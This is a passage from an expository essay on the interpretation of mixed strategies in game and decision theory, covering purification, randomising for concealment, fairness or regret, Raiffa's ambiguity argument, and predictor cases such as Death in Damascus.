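| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.53 | 0.489 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.499 |

When ε = 0.1, an Even whose δ is 1 gets about 0.077 from heads and about 0.023 from tails, so this player has a reason to play heads and does. An Even whose δ is 0 has an equally good reason to play tails. Even is indifferent only if δ is exactly at the cutoff, which has probability zero. Odd can't see Even's δ, so to Odd, Even looks like someone who plays heads with probability 0.513.

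As the bonus shrinks, both probabilities approach one half, the mixture of the original game. This proportion comes from the payoffs of matching pennies, not the range of δ, because the opponent could exploit any other proportion. If the bonuses followed another distribution, the cutoffs would move until about half of the possible values lay above them. Harsanyi's theorem extends this to almost all finite games, and the same small disturbances work for every equilibrium of a game, so a theorist doesn't have to choose them to fit a particular equilibrium.

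This solves the previous section's problem, that players have no reason to mix, but only because the players no longer mix. Zollman points out that this helps someone modelling behaviour but is a problem for someone looking for a justification of coin flips. Harsanyi's players get all the benefits of being unpredictable without ever randomising.

### The manager's breakfast

Osborne and Rubinstein raise three objections to explaining mixtures by private information that does not affect the payoffs, such as a player's mood. First, they find it hard to believe that deliberate behaviour depends on factors the player regards as irrelevant, since people usually give reasons for their choices. Second, such behaviour would be fragile. If a manager sets prices according to what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs may alter how often he chooses each price, and so upset his competitors'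 expectations. Third, anyone who applies the theory to a real market should identify the hidden factors and show that they vary enough to produce the required probabilities, which economists who use mixed equilibria rarely do.

Harsanyi's version avoids the first of these, since his players act on a bonus that matters to them, though only slightly. When ε is 0.01, the bonus is never worth more than two hundredths of the stake, yet it decides the choice every time. The demand to name the hidden factors still applies in full. In poker the factor is the card a player holds, but somebody would have to find it in price competition or a penalty kick.

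Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that part of the trouble is the word "strategy". Game theorists define a strategy as a player's plan of action, but he holds that they don't use the word consistently, and mixed strategies are one of his three cases. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it a good one. In the game with the large prize, the probability of one eighth is needed to explain why Row finds Top and Bottom equally attractive, but it doesn't help Column decide what to do.

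Rubinstein also holds that a good model should contain the factors that the decision-makers themselves see as relevant, even if these factors do not match the physical facts. This is a reason to leave out hidden signals that the players would dismiss as irrelevant, and to include a coin if they think of themselves as flipping one. Rubinstein (2026) goes further, writing that he never regarded a model as a description of the world or a tool for prediction, and that he has seen economic models as fables since the early nineties. Someone who agrees will not expect the one eighth to correspond to anything measurable. Most applied researchers do expect that, so for them the four readings are different claims.

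### Mixing for fear of being found out

Reny and Robson tried to combine concealment with private information. In their model, each player has a private estimate of how likely the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy. An opponent who finds it out learns the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

Matching pennies shows the effect. Suppose Even plays heads with probability *p* and thinks there is a chance *t* that Odd has discovered *p*. If Odd has, Odd picks the better reply and Even averages −|2*p* − 1|. If Odd hasn't, and is equally likely to play heads or tails, Even averages zero. Even's expected payoff is therefore −*t*|2*p* − 1|. If *t* is 0.1, Even loses 0.02 on average by playing heads 60 per cent of the time and 0.1 by always playing heads. A fair coin flip has an expected loss of zero, so Even strictly prefers it whenever *t* is above zero, however small.

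The two hunters of the first section are in the opposite position, because a hunter who means to go for the deer wants the other to find out. Suppose the other hunter finds out with probability *t* and joins in, and otherwise hunts the deer with probability 0.49. Hunting the deer is then worth 2*t* + 0.98(1 − *t*), and settling for a hare is worth 1. A hunter who thinks *t* is above about two per cent should therefore go for the deer, and otherwise take the hare. If just under half of hunters are above that level, the even mixture appears even though no hunter randomises.

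*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* shows that, for two-player games outside exceptional cases, its model has an equilibrium close to the original mixed one in which nearly every player strictly prefers what they do. The paper therefore treats the probabilities as a combination of deliberate randomising by the player and the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player is using. Some deliberate randomising must remain when the best replies among the strategies in use form a cycle, as they do in matching pennies and le Her.

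This is the best case for thinking that players actually randomise, because it gives them a reason to do so, which the standard equilibrium does not. It assumes that an opponent might learn a player's probabilities without learning what the player will do. That is plausible for someone who has watched a poker player for years, but less so for strangers who meet once.

### Telling the readings apart

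Suppose a thousand pairs of people each play matching pennies once, and about half of the Evens show heads. All four readings fit this result, but they imply different things about what else an observer would find.

If the players choose at random, a player in the role of Even cannot say beforehand which face they will show. If the same people play again, about half of those who showed heads the first time will show tails, and no one could tell which half from anything about them. If the probability of one half is instead a share of the population, the people who showed heads may well do so again, and you can predict a player's choice by finding out who the player is.

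When players act on private information, an observer can predict a player's choice by finding out what the player knows. In the purified game with ε = 0.1, every Even with a δ above 0.46 plays heads and every other Even plays tails, so anyone who could see these values would predict every choice correctly. Unlike the odds of a fair coin, the proportions of heads and tails could also change with something outside the game, as the manager's prices change with the cost of eggs.

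The belief reading allows all of these results, and would also have allowed all thousand Evens to show heads. It predicts what each Odd would say beforehand if asked how likely heads was. Harsanyi's players need such an estimate too, because their cutoffs depend on it, but his theory also predicts what they will do. The members of Nash's populations don't need an estimate, and neither does a player who flips a fair coin for safety.

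Only the concealment reading requires the agent to use something random in deciding. The random result may come from dice or from a subroutine in the agent's own decision process, but the agent has to call for it and act on it. Aumann's players, the members of Nash's populations and Harsanyi's players with their bonuses can all follow fixed rules. A mood that Harsanyi's theory treats as private information may arise inside the agent and vary as erratically as coin tosses. But the agent acts on the mood as a reason to prefer one option, whereas it tosses a coin because the result gives it no such reason.

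## Choosing a distribution and flipping a coin

A player who leaves a choice to a coin performs two physical actions, first flipping the coin and then either following the result or doing something else. The mixed strategy "heads with probability one half, tails with probability one half" is a pair of numbers, not a third action. As *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) points out, such numbers describe only the statistics of a procedure's results, so the player still needs a procedure whose results have those statistics.

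Flipping a coin takes time, and other people can watch it and reward or punish it. In *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, Shao (2025) describes a New York City judge who flipped a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. Critics objected to the coin flip, not the length of the sentence. If the judge's sentences had varied just as much with the judge's mood, the distribution would have been the same, but there would have been no coin flip to criticise.

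A distribution is not an event, and nobody can see it. If a judge gives one sentence of 30 days, an observer can conclude only that 30 days had a probability above zero. Many similar cases would narrow the observer's estimate of the distribution, provided the judge used the same probabilities throughout.

A person can also flip a coin without playing a mixed strategy. Suppose a diner who wants fish flips a fair coin between fish and lamb, gets lamb, and orders the fish anyway. He would have ordered it however the coin landed. Zollman quotes a verse by the Danish poet Piet Hein that recommends flipping a penny to find out what you want, because while it is in the air you notice which side you are hoping for.

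Conversely, a player can use a mixed strategy without flipping a coin, for example by asking a friend to choose at random. Zollman's test is whether the agent chooses to be less certain of its own action than it could be. Someone who hasn't decided what to order for lunch tomorrow fails this test, because they haven't chosen to stay uncertain and will know their order once they decide.

### Being seen to flip

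In one of Zollman's examples, a judgmental acquaintance offers you a tray with two cookies, one much larger than the other. If you take the larger one, he will think you greedy, and if you take the smaller one, he will accuse you of false modesty. But he approves of people who flip a coin to decide.

Suppose the large cookie is worth 2 to you, the small one is worth 1, and his bad opinion lowers your payoff by 3. Taking the large cookie without flipping a coin then gives you −1, and taking the small one gives you −2. An even mixture of the two would average −1.5. But if he sees you flip, you get one of the cookies without his bad opinion, which averages 1.5. If you hide the result, you could take the large cookie whatever the coin shows and get 2.

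The flip is worth more than either choice because it changes what the acquaintance thinks. Real people seem to react similarly. Zollman cites experiments by Bicchieri and Chavez, who found that people more readily forgave an apparently unfair division if it followed a coin flip, even when the person who gained could have divided fairly without flipping. Scientists who assign patients to treatments at random may have a similar motive. A researcher whose colleague suspects her of favouring one treatment can convince him by assigning patients at random, even if she thinks another assignment would teach her more.

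In all these cases, "flip a coin" needs its own row in the payoff table, with payoffs that are not averages of the other rows. Zollman makes the same point about a traveller who enjoys the suspense of choosing her flight by coin flip. A theorist can allow for her enjoyment by treating "short flight, chosen by coin" and "short flight, chosen directly" as different outcomes, but then the coin flip leads to new outcomes instead of mixing the original ones.

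### The coin as a private signal

A theorist can write the coin into the game as a chance event that does nothing except randomise. In le Her, suppose Paul draws a whole number from one to eight, each equally likely, before deciding what to do with a seven, and only he sees the number. A pure strategy in this larger game fixes what he does with the seven for each of the eight numbers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such plans. One is to switch on a one, two or three and hold otherwise. Paul decides nothing at random under this plan, but because Pierre can't see the number, he must treat Paul as switching with probability three eighths when Paul has a seven.

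A mixed strategy can be represented as a function from a random signal to pure strategies. Aumann (1964), in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games*, defined mixed strategies this way because in some infinite games it is hard to define a distribution over the pure strategies directly. In Landsburg's *Quantum Game Theory* (2011), the player selects a distribution, chooses a random quantity that has this distribution, observes its value, and plays accordingly.

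The function contains more detail than the distribution. Of Paul's 256 plans, 56 call for switching on exactly three numbers, so they all have the same distribution, three eighths switch and five eighths hold. Two others, "always switch" and "always hold", do not depend on the number.

"Flip and obey" is therefore a pure strategy of the larger game. Its expected payoffs match those of the original mixed strategy only if the player obeys the signal and the signal is free, private and independent of everything else that matters. In equilibrium, switching and holding earn Paul the same, so he would not draw the number if doing so lowered his payoff at all. If Pierre could see the number, he would switch his eight whenever Paul was about to switch and hold it otherwise. Paul would then win 2,828 chances in 5,525, which he could have guaranteed without any counters.

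It matters just as much that the players randomise independently. In the game where each player either insists on a favourite plan or gives way, two players who each insist two thirds of the time, independently, get an average payoff of 2/3 each. They could instead use a signal that both can see, such as Landsburg's example, the price of wheat in the *Wall Street Journal*. If one player insists when the price's last digit is even and the other when it is odd, exactly one insists each time. If even and odd digits are equally common, each player averages 1.5.

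Landsburg also gives an example in which the first player can choose between two randomising devices. Each produces the instruction to insist half the time, and the second player has a similar device. Her first device's instruction differs from his three times in four, and her second's differs from his five times in six. If both players follow their instructions, her average payoff is 1.125 with the first device and 1.25 with the second. Both of her devices have the same distribution, one half on each instruction, so a player who chose only a distribution could not pick the better device.

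### The Bayesian argument against randomising

Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent has a probability for every way the world might be and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the argument that such an agent never gains by randomising, even if the randomising device is perfect and costs nothing. It needs these premises:

- The agent has a probability for each possible state of the world. In a game, the state includes what the other players do.
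- An action has the same payoff in a given state whether the agent picks it directly or a coin selects it.
- The agent's choice, including the choice to randomise, does not affect which state obtains, and the coin's result is independent of the state.
- The agent ranks options by expected payoff.

Write *p*(*s*) for the probability of state *s*, *δ*(*a*) for the probability that the mixture gives to action *a*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of that action in that state. The expected payoff of the mixture is

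*V*(*δ*) = Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₐ *δ*(*a*) *U*(*a*, *s*) = Σₐ *δ*(*a*) [Σₛ *p*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*)].

The part in square brackets is the expected payoff of action *a* on its own, so the mixture's expected payoff is again an average of its actions' expected payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

Icard's example is a driver who comes to a stop sign at an empty crossing. Stopping costs 1.1 in time and wear. Driving through costs nothing unless a patrol officer is watching, which has a probability of 0.1 and would mean a fine of 20. The expected cost of driving through is 2, so the driver should stop. Deciding by a fair coin has an expected cost of 1.55, and any coin that could come up "drive" does worse than stopping.

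If the two costs were equal, the driver could flip a coin, but would have no reason to. Zollman notes that every weighted coin would then be as good as a fair one, so the argument doesn't explain why people in this position usually want a fair coin.

Anyone who strictly prefers a coin must therefore reject one of the premises or add some limit on what the agent can do. In the cookie case, an action's payoff depends on how the agent chose it. If an opponent can predict the agent's choice, the state is not independent of that choice. An agent with too little memory may be unable to carry out the best definite plan. Icard adds that people often have to act before they have worked out any probabilities. A football goalkeeper with no time to find a better plan may reasonably settle for a coin's even chance of diving the right way.

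Some theorists reject the premise that agents should rank options by expected payoff. Zollman describes a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent may give extra weight to the chance of doing well. In his example, state 1 has a probability of 0.1 and state 2 has a probability of 0.9.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action A** | −10 | 2 |
| **Action B** | 10 | −2 |

To value an option, Buchak's agent starts with the option's worst payoff. For each step up to a better payoff, the agent adds the size of the step multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well. If the adjustment is a square root, A is worth −10 + 12√0.9, or about 1.4, and B is worth −2 + 12√0.1, or about 1.8. A mixture that gives A a probability of 0.517 is worth about 2.4, so this agent strictly prefers tossing a weighted coin to choosing either action. The agent likes risk, and the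 coin makes all four payoffs possible.

### Raiffa's coin

The best-known challenge to the premise about probabilities comes from a 1961 exchange between Daniel Ellsberg and Howard Raiffa. Ellsberg had argued that many people would rather bet on known chances than on unknown ones. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the second holds green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. You may bet on white from the first urn, or on green or yellow from the second, and you win if the ball drawn from that urn is your colour. The table gives the chance of winning for each colour of ball drawn from the second urn.

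| | Ball is green | Ball is yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on green** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bet on yellow** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bet on white** | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| **Fair coin between green and yellow** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many people bet on white, although no assignment of probabilities makes it the best bet. If yellow has a probability of 49 per cent or less, green must have at least 51 per cent and is the better bet. A Bayesian would bet on green or yellow and would not need a coin. But a person who can't put a probability on green may judge each bet by its worst case and choose white, because it guarantees a 49 per cent chance of winning, while green or yellow might have no chance at all.

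Raiffa replied that such a person should flip a fair coin between green and yellow. Whatever colour the ball is, the coin has a 50 per cent chance of matching it, which is better than the chance white offers. The mixture is better than either bet alone, and the Bayesian argument does not apply because the person has no probabilities to average with.

*Mixed extensions of decision problems under uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) calls the coin a hedge because it replaces an unknown chance with a known one. This requires the coin's probabilities to be objective chances, not beliefs. The paper defines people as uncertainty-averse if, whenever they find two actions equally good, they find an even mixture of the two at least as good as either. A Bayesian meets this condition trivially, being indifferent between the mixture and each action. Someone who judges actions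 by their worst case can strictly prefer the mixture, as in the urn example.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, objects that Raiffa evaluated the coin in only one of two natural ways. Raiffa considered each colour of ball in turn and found an even chance of winning. One can instead consider each side of the coin in turn. Heads leaves you with a bet on green and tails with a bet on yellow, and neither bet guarantees anything. On this view the coin doesn't help.

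Saito regards both views as legitimate and gives Raiffa's a weight of *δ*, between 0 and 1. For someone who considers every composition of the urn possible and judges each bet by the worst one, the coin is worth *δ* × 1/2 + (1 − *δ*) × 0, or *δ*/2. They prefer the coin to the bet on white only if *δ* is above 0.98. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) relates the difference between the two views to timing. Randomising after the state is settled can hedge against uncertainty, while randomising beforehand leaves the person with an uncertain bet.

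Kuzmics and colleagues tested how people respond to the two views. Some participants watched a video that analysed the coin bet for each colour of ball, as Raiffa did. Others watched one that analysed it for each side of the coin, and a third group watched both. In one set of sessions, the coin toss was an explicit option. A third party tossed the coin, and the experimenters placed the bet that matched the result. In the other set, the only options listed were white, green and yellow, and a video suggested that participants could imagine a coin toss and bet accordingly.

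| | Coin on the list: chose coin | Coin on the list: chose white | Coin not on the list: chose white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No video** | 26% | 37% | 45% |
| **Ball-by-ball video** | 67% | 29% | 27% |
| **Side-by-side video** | 41% | 41% | not run |
| **Both videos** | 55% | 23% | 58% |

The ball-by-ball video made the coin much more popular, which suggests that many people had not seen Raiffa's argument for themselves. After both videos, 23 per cent of those who could leave the toss and the bet to other people bet on white, compared with 58 per cent of those who would have had to toss an imaginary coin and obey it. The groups had only about 60 people each, and the researchers thought of this comparison after seeing the data, but the difference is large. They infer that up to 35 per cent of people would want a randomising device because they can't make a random choice and stick to it on their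 own. The experiment cannot distinguish people who distrusted an imaginary coin from people who doubted they would obey it.

### Obeying the coin

Suppose you accept Raiffa's argument, flip the coin and get heads, which means betting on green. That bet guarantees nothing, while another flip would again guarantee an even chance. You therefore have the same reason to flip again as you had to flip the first time, and you will still have it however the coin lands. Kuzmics and colleagues note that you might go on flipping without end, or give up and bet on white after all.

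Zollman thinks the central difficulty for anyone who strictly prefers a mixture to one of the actions in it is that, when that action comes up, they will be sorry to learn the result and will want to flip again. If the coin selects A, worth 1.4, Buchak's agent will also wish it had simply chosen B, worth 1.8. The same problem arises when someone flips a coin to be fair. A father who can't attend both his daughter's softball game and his son's concert may flip a coin to give them equal chances. Once it has landed, the chances are no longer equal, and the child who lost can ask for another flip on the same grounds as the first.

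Using a coin does not always create this difficulty. If Odd is equally likely to show heads or tails in matching pennies, Even averages zero whether he follows the coin, goes against it or flips again, so he has no reason either to follow it or to go against it. In the cookie case, you don't need a second flip once the acquaintance has seen the first, but you are tempted to take the large cookie when the coin lands on the side for the small one.

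Battigalli and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming commitment, meaning that the decision-maker delegates the choice to a random device and can't change the action it selects. It then doesn't matter whether the coin lands before or after the draw from the urn, because either way the chance of winning is one half whatever the colour of the ball. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that a cautious person who can randomise and is bound by the result will only make choices that some assignment of probabilities could justify, which rules out the bet on white.

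That answer works when someone else places the bet, as the experimenters did. It is less convincing for a person alone with a coin, who can still bet on whatever they like. We can assume that the person will follow the coin in order to calculate the mixed strategy's payoffs, but that assumption doesn't give them a reason to follow it.

Another approach requires people's later preferences to agree with their earlier plans, which economists call dynamic consistency. Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) show that people who meet this requirement are indifferent to coins that land before the uncertainty resolves. They would be willing to obey Raiffa's coin but would gain nothing by flipping it first. They can still strictly prefer some coins that land after the uncertainty resolves, when they can no longer revise their choice.

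### A coin against regret

Shao defends random decisions on the grounds that they reduce regret, a reason unrelated to unknown probabilities. People feel regret when they realise that another choice would have turned out better. Shao argues that they feel less of it when they choose by flipping a coin, because they feel less in control of the result.

Suppose you remember liking only one of two restaurants, but can't remember which. The better one is worth 10 and the other 5, so choosing either has an expected payoff of 7.5, minus the regret you expect to feel if you pick the wrong one. Flipping a coin also has an expected payoff of 7.5, but with less regret to subtract, so on this account it is strictly better than choosing either restaurant yourself.

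Shao extends the argument to unequal options. If you are 51 per cent confident that restaurant A is better, then before counting regret, choosing A is worth 7.55, choosing B is worth 7.45 and flipping a fair coin is worth 7.5. The coin beats choosing A if it reduces your expected regret by more than 0.05. Shao presents this case more tentatively, because someone who chose A on the best information available may have no reason for regret.

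Regret can also give people a reason to obey the coin. When the restaurants look equally good, overruling the coin would make the choice yours again and bring back the extra regret. This reason is weaker when the options are unequal. Suppose A's expected payoff is 0.10 higher than B's, and the coin reduces expected regret by 0.08 whichever restaurant it selects. Flipping then beats choosing A by 0.03, because it lowers expected payoff by only 0.05. But if the coin selects B, switching to A gains 0.10 in expected payoff and adds only 0.08 in expected regret, so you should disobey even if you flipped intending to obey.

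The philosopher Eugene Chislenko objects that before you can flip a coin between two equal options, you have to choose a coin and decide which option is heads. You can't settle all of these choices with more coins, and if you have another way to settle them, you could use it to pick the restaurant. Shao replies that the other methods don't reduce regret.

The evidence for the effect is indirect. Shao cites research that links regret to a sense of control and to the habit of always seeking the best option, but doesn't measure how much regret a coin removes. A coin may make some people feel worse. In a study by Keren and Teigen, which Shao also cites, participants sometimes approved of random procedures in theory but refused to use them, even when told that the options were equally good.

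If Shao is right, an option's payoff depends on how you came to choose it. Flipping a coin is then a separate option with its own payoff, as it was with the cookies. Shao doubts that people would feel as detached if they tried to randomise in their heads instead, because their own beliefs would probably influence the choice. So two people could choose between the restaurants with the same probabilities, but only the one who used a coin would avoid the regret.

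## Randomising against someone who predicts the choice

The Bayesian argument against randomising assumes that the agent's choice has no connection with the state of the world. That assumption fails when a predictor (Death, in one well-known example) forecasts the choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses.

### Death in Damascus

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1978) describe a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in ahead of time using very reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in.

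Causal decision theory, probably the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers, ranks actions by what they would bring about. Its usual test is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the million is already there or not and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, ranks actions by how good a result you should expect if you learned that you had performed them. It favours taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually find the million.

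Unlike the causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, the man in Damascus can't stick to his decision. If he decides to stay, he has reason to think that the book lists Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. If he decides on Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. Philosophers call an option ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who has settled on it, so neither city is ratifiable.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, proposed randomising as the solution. He treated the story as a game in which the man gets −100 for meeting Death and 0 for escaping. The game has the structure of matching pennies, with Death as the player who wants a match. If the man goes to each city with probability one half, he averages −50 wherever Death waits. If he goes to Damascus with probability 0.6, Death can lower his average to −60 by waiting there.

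This depends on Harper's stated assumption that Death can predict which mixture the man will choose, but not the result of the chance device that carries it out, whether the device is inside the man or outside him.

### Randomising and being torn

Harper thought the man might not need a coin, because his own reasoning could serve the same purpose. He used a model of deliberation by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent assigns probabilities to his own actions as well as to the state of the world. At each step, the agent compares each action's expected payoff with the average for all the actions, weighted by his current probability of taking each. He raises the probabilities of actions that beat this average, lowers the rest, and then revises his beliefs about the predictor to match.

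In the Damascus case, leaning towards one city makes the other look better, so the man ends up equally inclined towards both. Harper concluded that he would have "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he were forced to choose, he would go to each city with probability one half.

"Mixed decision" therefore has two meanings in this literature. It can be an act of randomising, in which the agent uses a device and follows the result. It can also be a state of mind, the probabilities that the agent gives to his own actions when deliberation comes to rest. A variation of Harper's shows that the numbers can differ. Suppose that staying in Damascus is worth 5 extra, because the man could visit his mother. The mixture with the best guarantee is still one half each, which averages −47.5 wherever Death is. But a man who is sure that Death will be wherever he ends up finds the cities equally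 attractive only when he gives Damascus a probability of 0.525. (Harper puts both figures at one half.)

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, tentatively chose the second meaning. He wanted to protect the maxim that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and he tested it on a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Their deaths are worth 10 to him and his own is worth −100. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath, but that the chance is 90 per cent if he presses the button and zero if he doesn't. Before he decides, pressing is worth 8.9. Once he has decided to press, it is worth −89 (Arntzenius prints −80), and he regrets the decision. If he decides against it, pressing becomes attractive again. His deliberation settles when he gives pressing a probability of about 0.10. His chance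 of being a psychopath is then one in eleven, and pressing and not pressing are both worth zero.

Arntzenius had two reasons for not reading this 0.10 as the setting of a chance device. First, people hardly ever have such a device, and certainly not "stored away in some convenient part of one's brain". Second, if they did have one, they would face a different problem, in which each setting of the device was a further pure act. The second reason applies to the random subroutine too. An agent who can call one has options that other agents lack, so the subroutine can't explain the probabilities of agents in general. It could still be useful to an agent who has it, as it would be to Harper's man. Arntzenius's own reading has a drawback, which he calls "odd, to say the least". On his view, decision theory evaluates how confident people should be about what they will do, and is no longer a guide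 to what they should do.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) also describes deliberation as ending in a balanced state. He takes the final probabilities to measure the strength of the agent's motives for each action. The actions have equal expected payoffs in this state, so the agent may rationally perform any of them. However, the balance may not be unique. In Joyce's main example, someone deciding whether to shoot a king may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes them miss. The final probability of shooting is 0.6 if the agent holds fixed what shooting would reveal about the lesion, and 0.4 if the agent holds fixed how the lesion affects people's behaviour. Joyce leans towards the second method but has no principled argument against the first.

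If a man is evenly torn between Aleppo and Damascus, something still has to break the tie. It might be a habit, such as going to whichever city comes first in the alphabet. A man with that habit is certain to go to Aleppo, and Death could know that. Harper's torn man has an even chance of escaping only if whatever breaks the tie is as hard for Death to predict as a coin toss.

### Two boxes and two kinds of host

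Plommer's *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) showed how much depends on what the predictor can foresee. A game show host wants to frustrate you, so he has put $100 in whichever of two closed boxes, A or B, he expects you not to open. You may open one box and keep what is in it, and opening A earns you an extra $10.

If you think the money is in A with probability *m*, opening A is worth 100*m* + 10 and opening B is worth 100(1 − *m*). The two are equal when *m* is 9/20. You will hold that belief if you expect to open A with probability 11/20 and think the host has matched his forecast to you.

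Skyrms's model reaches this point quickly. If you start out equally likely to open either box, A is worth 60 and B is worth 50, for an average of 55. One of the updating rules Joyce describes multiplies A's probability by A's payoff divided by the average, which gives 0.5 × 60/55, or about 0.545. The next step gives 0.5495, and the probability settles at 0.55.

Suppose you now use a device that selects A with probability 11/20. One kind of host can foresee this probability but not the device's result, so he predicts your choice by making his own independent draw with the same probabilities. He then puts the money in the box he didn't predict. Another kind of host foresees the result itself and always puts the money in the box the device doesn't select.

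| You open | The $100 is in | You get | Chance if he foresees only the probabilities | Chance if he foresees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $110 | 99/400 | 0 |
| A | B | $10 | 121/400 | 11/20 |
| B | A | $0 | 81/400 | 9/20 |
| B | B | $100 | 99/400 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **$55** | **$5.50** |

For the first host, the average is (99 × 110 + 121 × 10 + 99 × 100)/400 = $55. (Plommer prints 101/400 for one of the 99/400 chances.) For the second, it is 11/20 × 10 = $5.50, because you never get the $100. In both cases, you open A with probability 11/20 and the money is in A with probability 9/20. The cases differ only in whether your draw and the host's placement are independent.

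Against the first host, the mixture is ratifiable. Once you have settled on it, each box is worth $55, and so is any mixture of them. If you could set your probabilities before the host looked, you would instead open A with probability 0.525, which would average about 12 cents more. But A would then be worth $57.50 and B only $52.50, so you would want to drop that mixture and open A. Plommer's own version of this host is harsher. The host puts the money in B if your probability for A is above 11/20 and in A if it is below, and he randomises only at exactly 11/20. The 11/20 mixture is worth $55 against him too.

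No mixture is ratifiable against the host who foresees the result. If you open A with probability *p*, you get 10*p* dollars on average. But the $100 is in A with probability 1 − *p*, so opening A outright looks worth 100(1 − *p*) + 10 dollars, and opening B outright looks worth 100*p*. For any *p* strictly between zero and one, both amounts are more than the mixture's 10*p*. When *p* is 11/20, for example, opening either box outright looks worth $55, and the mixture looks worth $5.50.

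Plommer argues that Arntzenius and Skyrms miss this because they value a mixture by averaging the values of its actions. He compares their method to a bad bet. An animal shelter tosses a coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend suggests that you bet on dog if Tom is a cat, and on cat if Tom is a dog. Averaging the two fair bets makes this plan look fair, but you are certain to lose, because the coin toss that decides which bet you make also decides which bet wins.

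Johnny's mixture has the same flaw. It is worth zero by Arntzenius's method, but if Johnny presses the button with probability 0.10, and nine in ten of those who press are psychopaths, it is worth about −9. One could object that pressing the button because of a dice roll would tell Johnny nothing about his mental health. Plommer replies that this changes the case, since the story says that pressing is evidence of being a psychopath. He is right about the story, but a story like this leaves out any device that would break the connection between pressing and being a psychopath.

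Joyce shows that breaking the connection doesn't help in cases like this anyway. If Johnny uses dice unconnected to his mental health, his chance of being a psychopath stays at 1 per cent. Pressing is then worth 8.9 and an even chance of pressing 4.45, so he would rather press outright. Randomising helps against Death because Death responds to what the man is likely to do, whereas a lesion or a personality does not.

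Plommer and Harper disagree about which kind of predictor Death is. Plommer takes the point of the story to be that nobody can cheat Death, whereas a man with a coin could do so half the time if Death foresaw only probabilities. The rule about the appointment book supports Plommer, since it concerns where the man actually is. Harper treats Death as a weaker opponent, more like a very good poker player.

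### Paying for a coin

In *Dicing with Death* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed used the coin to object to causal decision theory. Lu retells the case in *On Dicing with Death*, where a merchant offers the man a fair coin for a small fee. Death can predict whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land. Surviving is worth 10 to the man and dying is worth 0.

Suppose the man assigns probability *a* to Death being in Aleppo. In causal terms, staying in Damascus is worth 10*a* and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *a*). These add up to 10, so the better option is always worth at least 5. The coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so a causal decision theorist never buys it, however low the fee. Yet people who buy the coin survive half the time, while people who choose a city themselves almost never do. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

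This repeats the Bayesian argument against randomising, with Death's location as the fixed state, so even a free coin can at best match the best option available without it. An evidential decision theorist rejects the premise that the choice and the state are independent, and would pay nearly 5 for the coin.

Lu defends the causal theory by asking how Death could predict everything about a person except one coin. Lu argues that the case is incomplete without an explanation, and that the plausible explanations weaken the intuition that the man should buy. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept the counterexample. They argue that causal theorists leave out one way the world depends on the agent, and propose functional decision theory, which also counts the effect of the agent's decision procedure on anyone who has modelled it. They acknowledge that a full version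 needs an account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions, which nobody has supplied.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post that borrows Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, asks what Death can foresee about a torn agent. Ahmed assumes that Death can predict whatever breaks the tie in the agent's mind. Schwarz works out the average payoffs with and without that assumption:

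| Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist who stays torn | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither the coin nor the tie-break** | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| **The coin only** | 5 | 0 |
| **The tie-break only** | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| **Both** | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row supports Ahmed. Schwarz doubts that a causal theorist would stay undecided there, since someone who knows that indecision means certain death would prefer any definite choice. But no definite choice is stable either, and neither is buying the coin. To support this last point, he raises the fee to the loss of both arms. A man who is confident that he will toss the coin can infer that Death's location has nothing to do with where he ends up, so going straight to Aleppo gives him the same chance of survival and he keeps his arms. Schwarz admits that it is "a little awkward" for a theory to license nothing,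 but he still ranks deciding to randomise as the best of the unstable states.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

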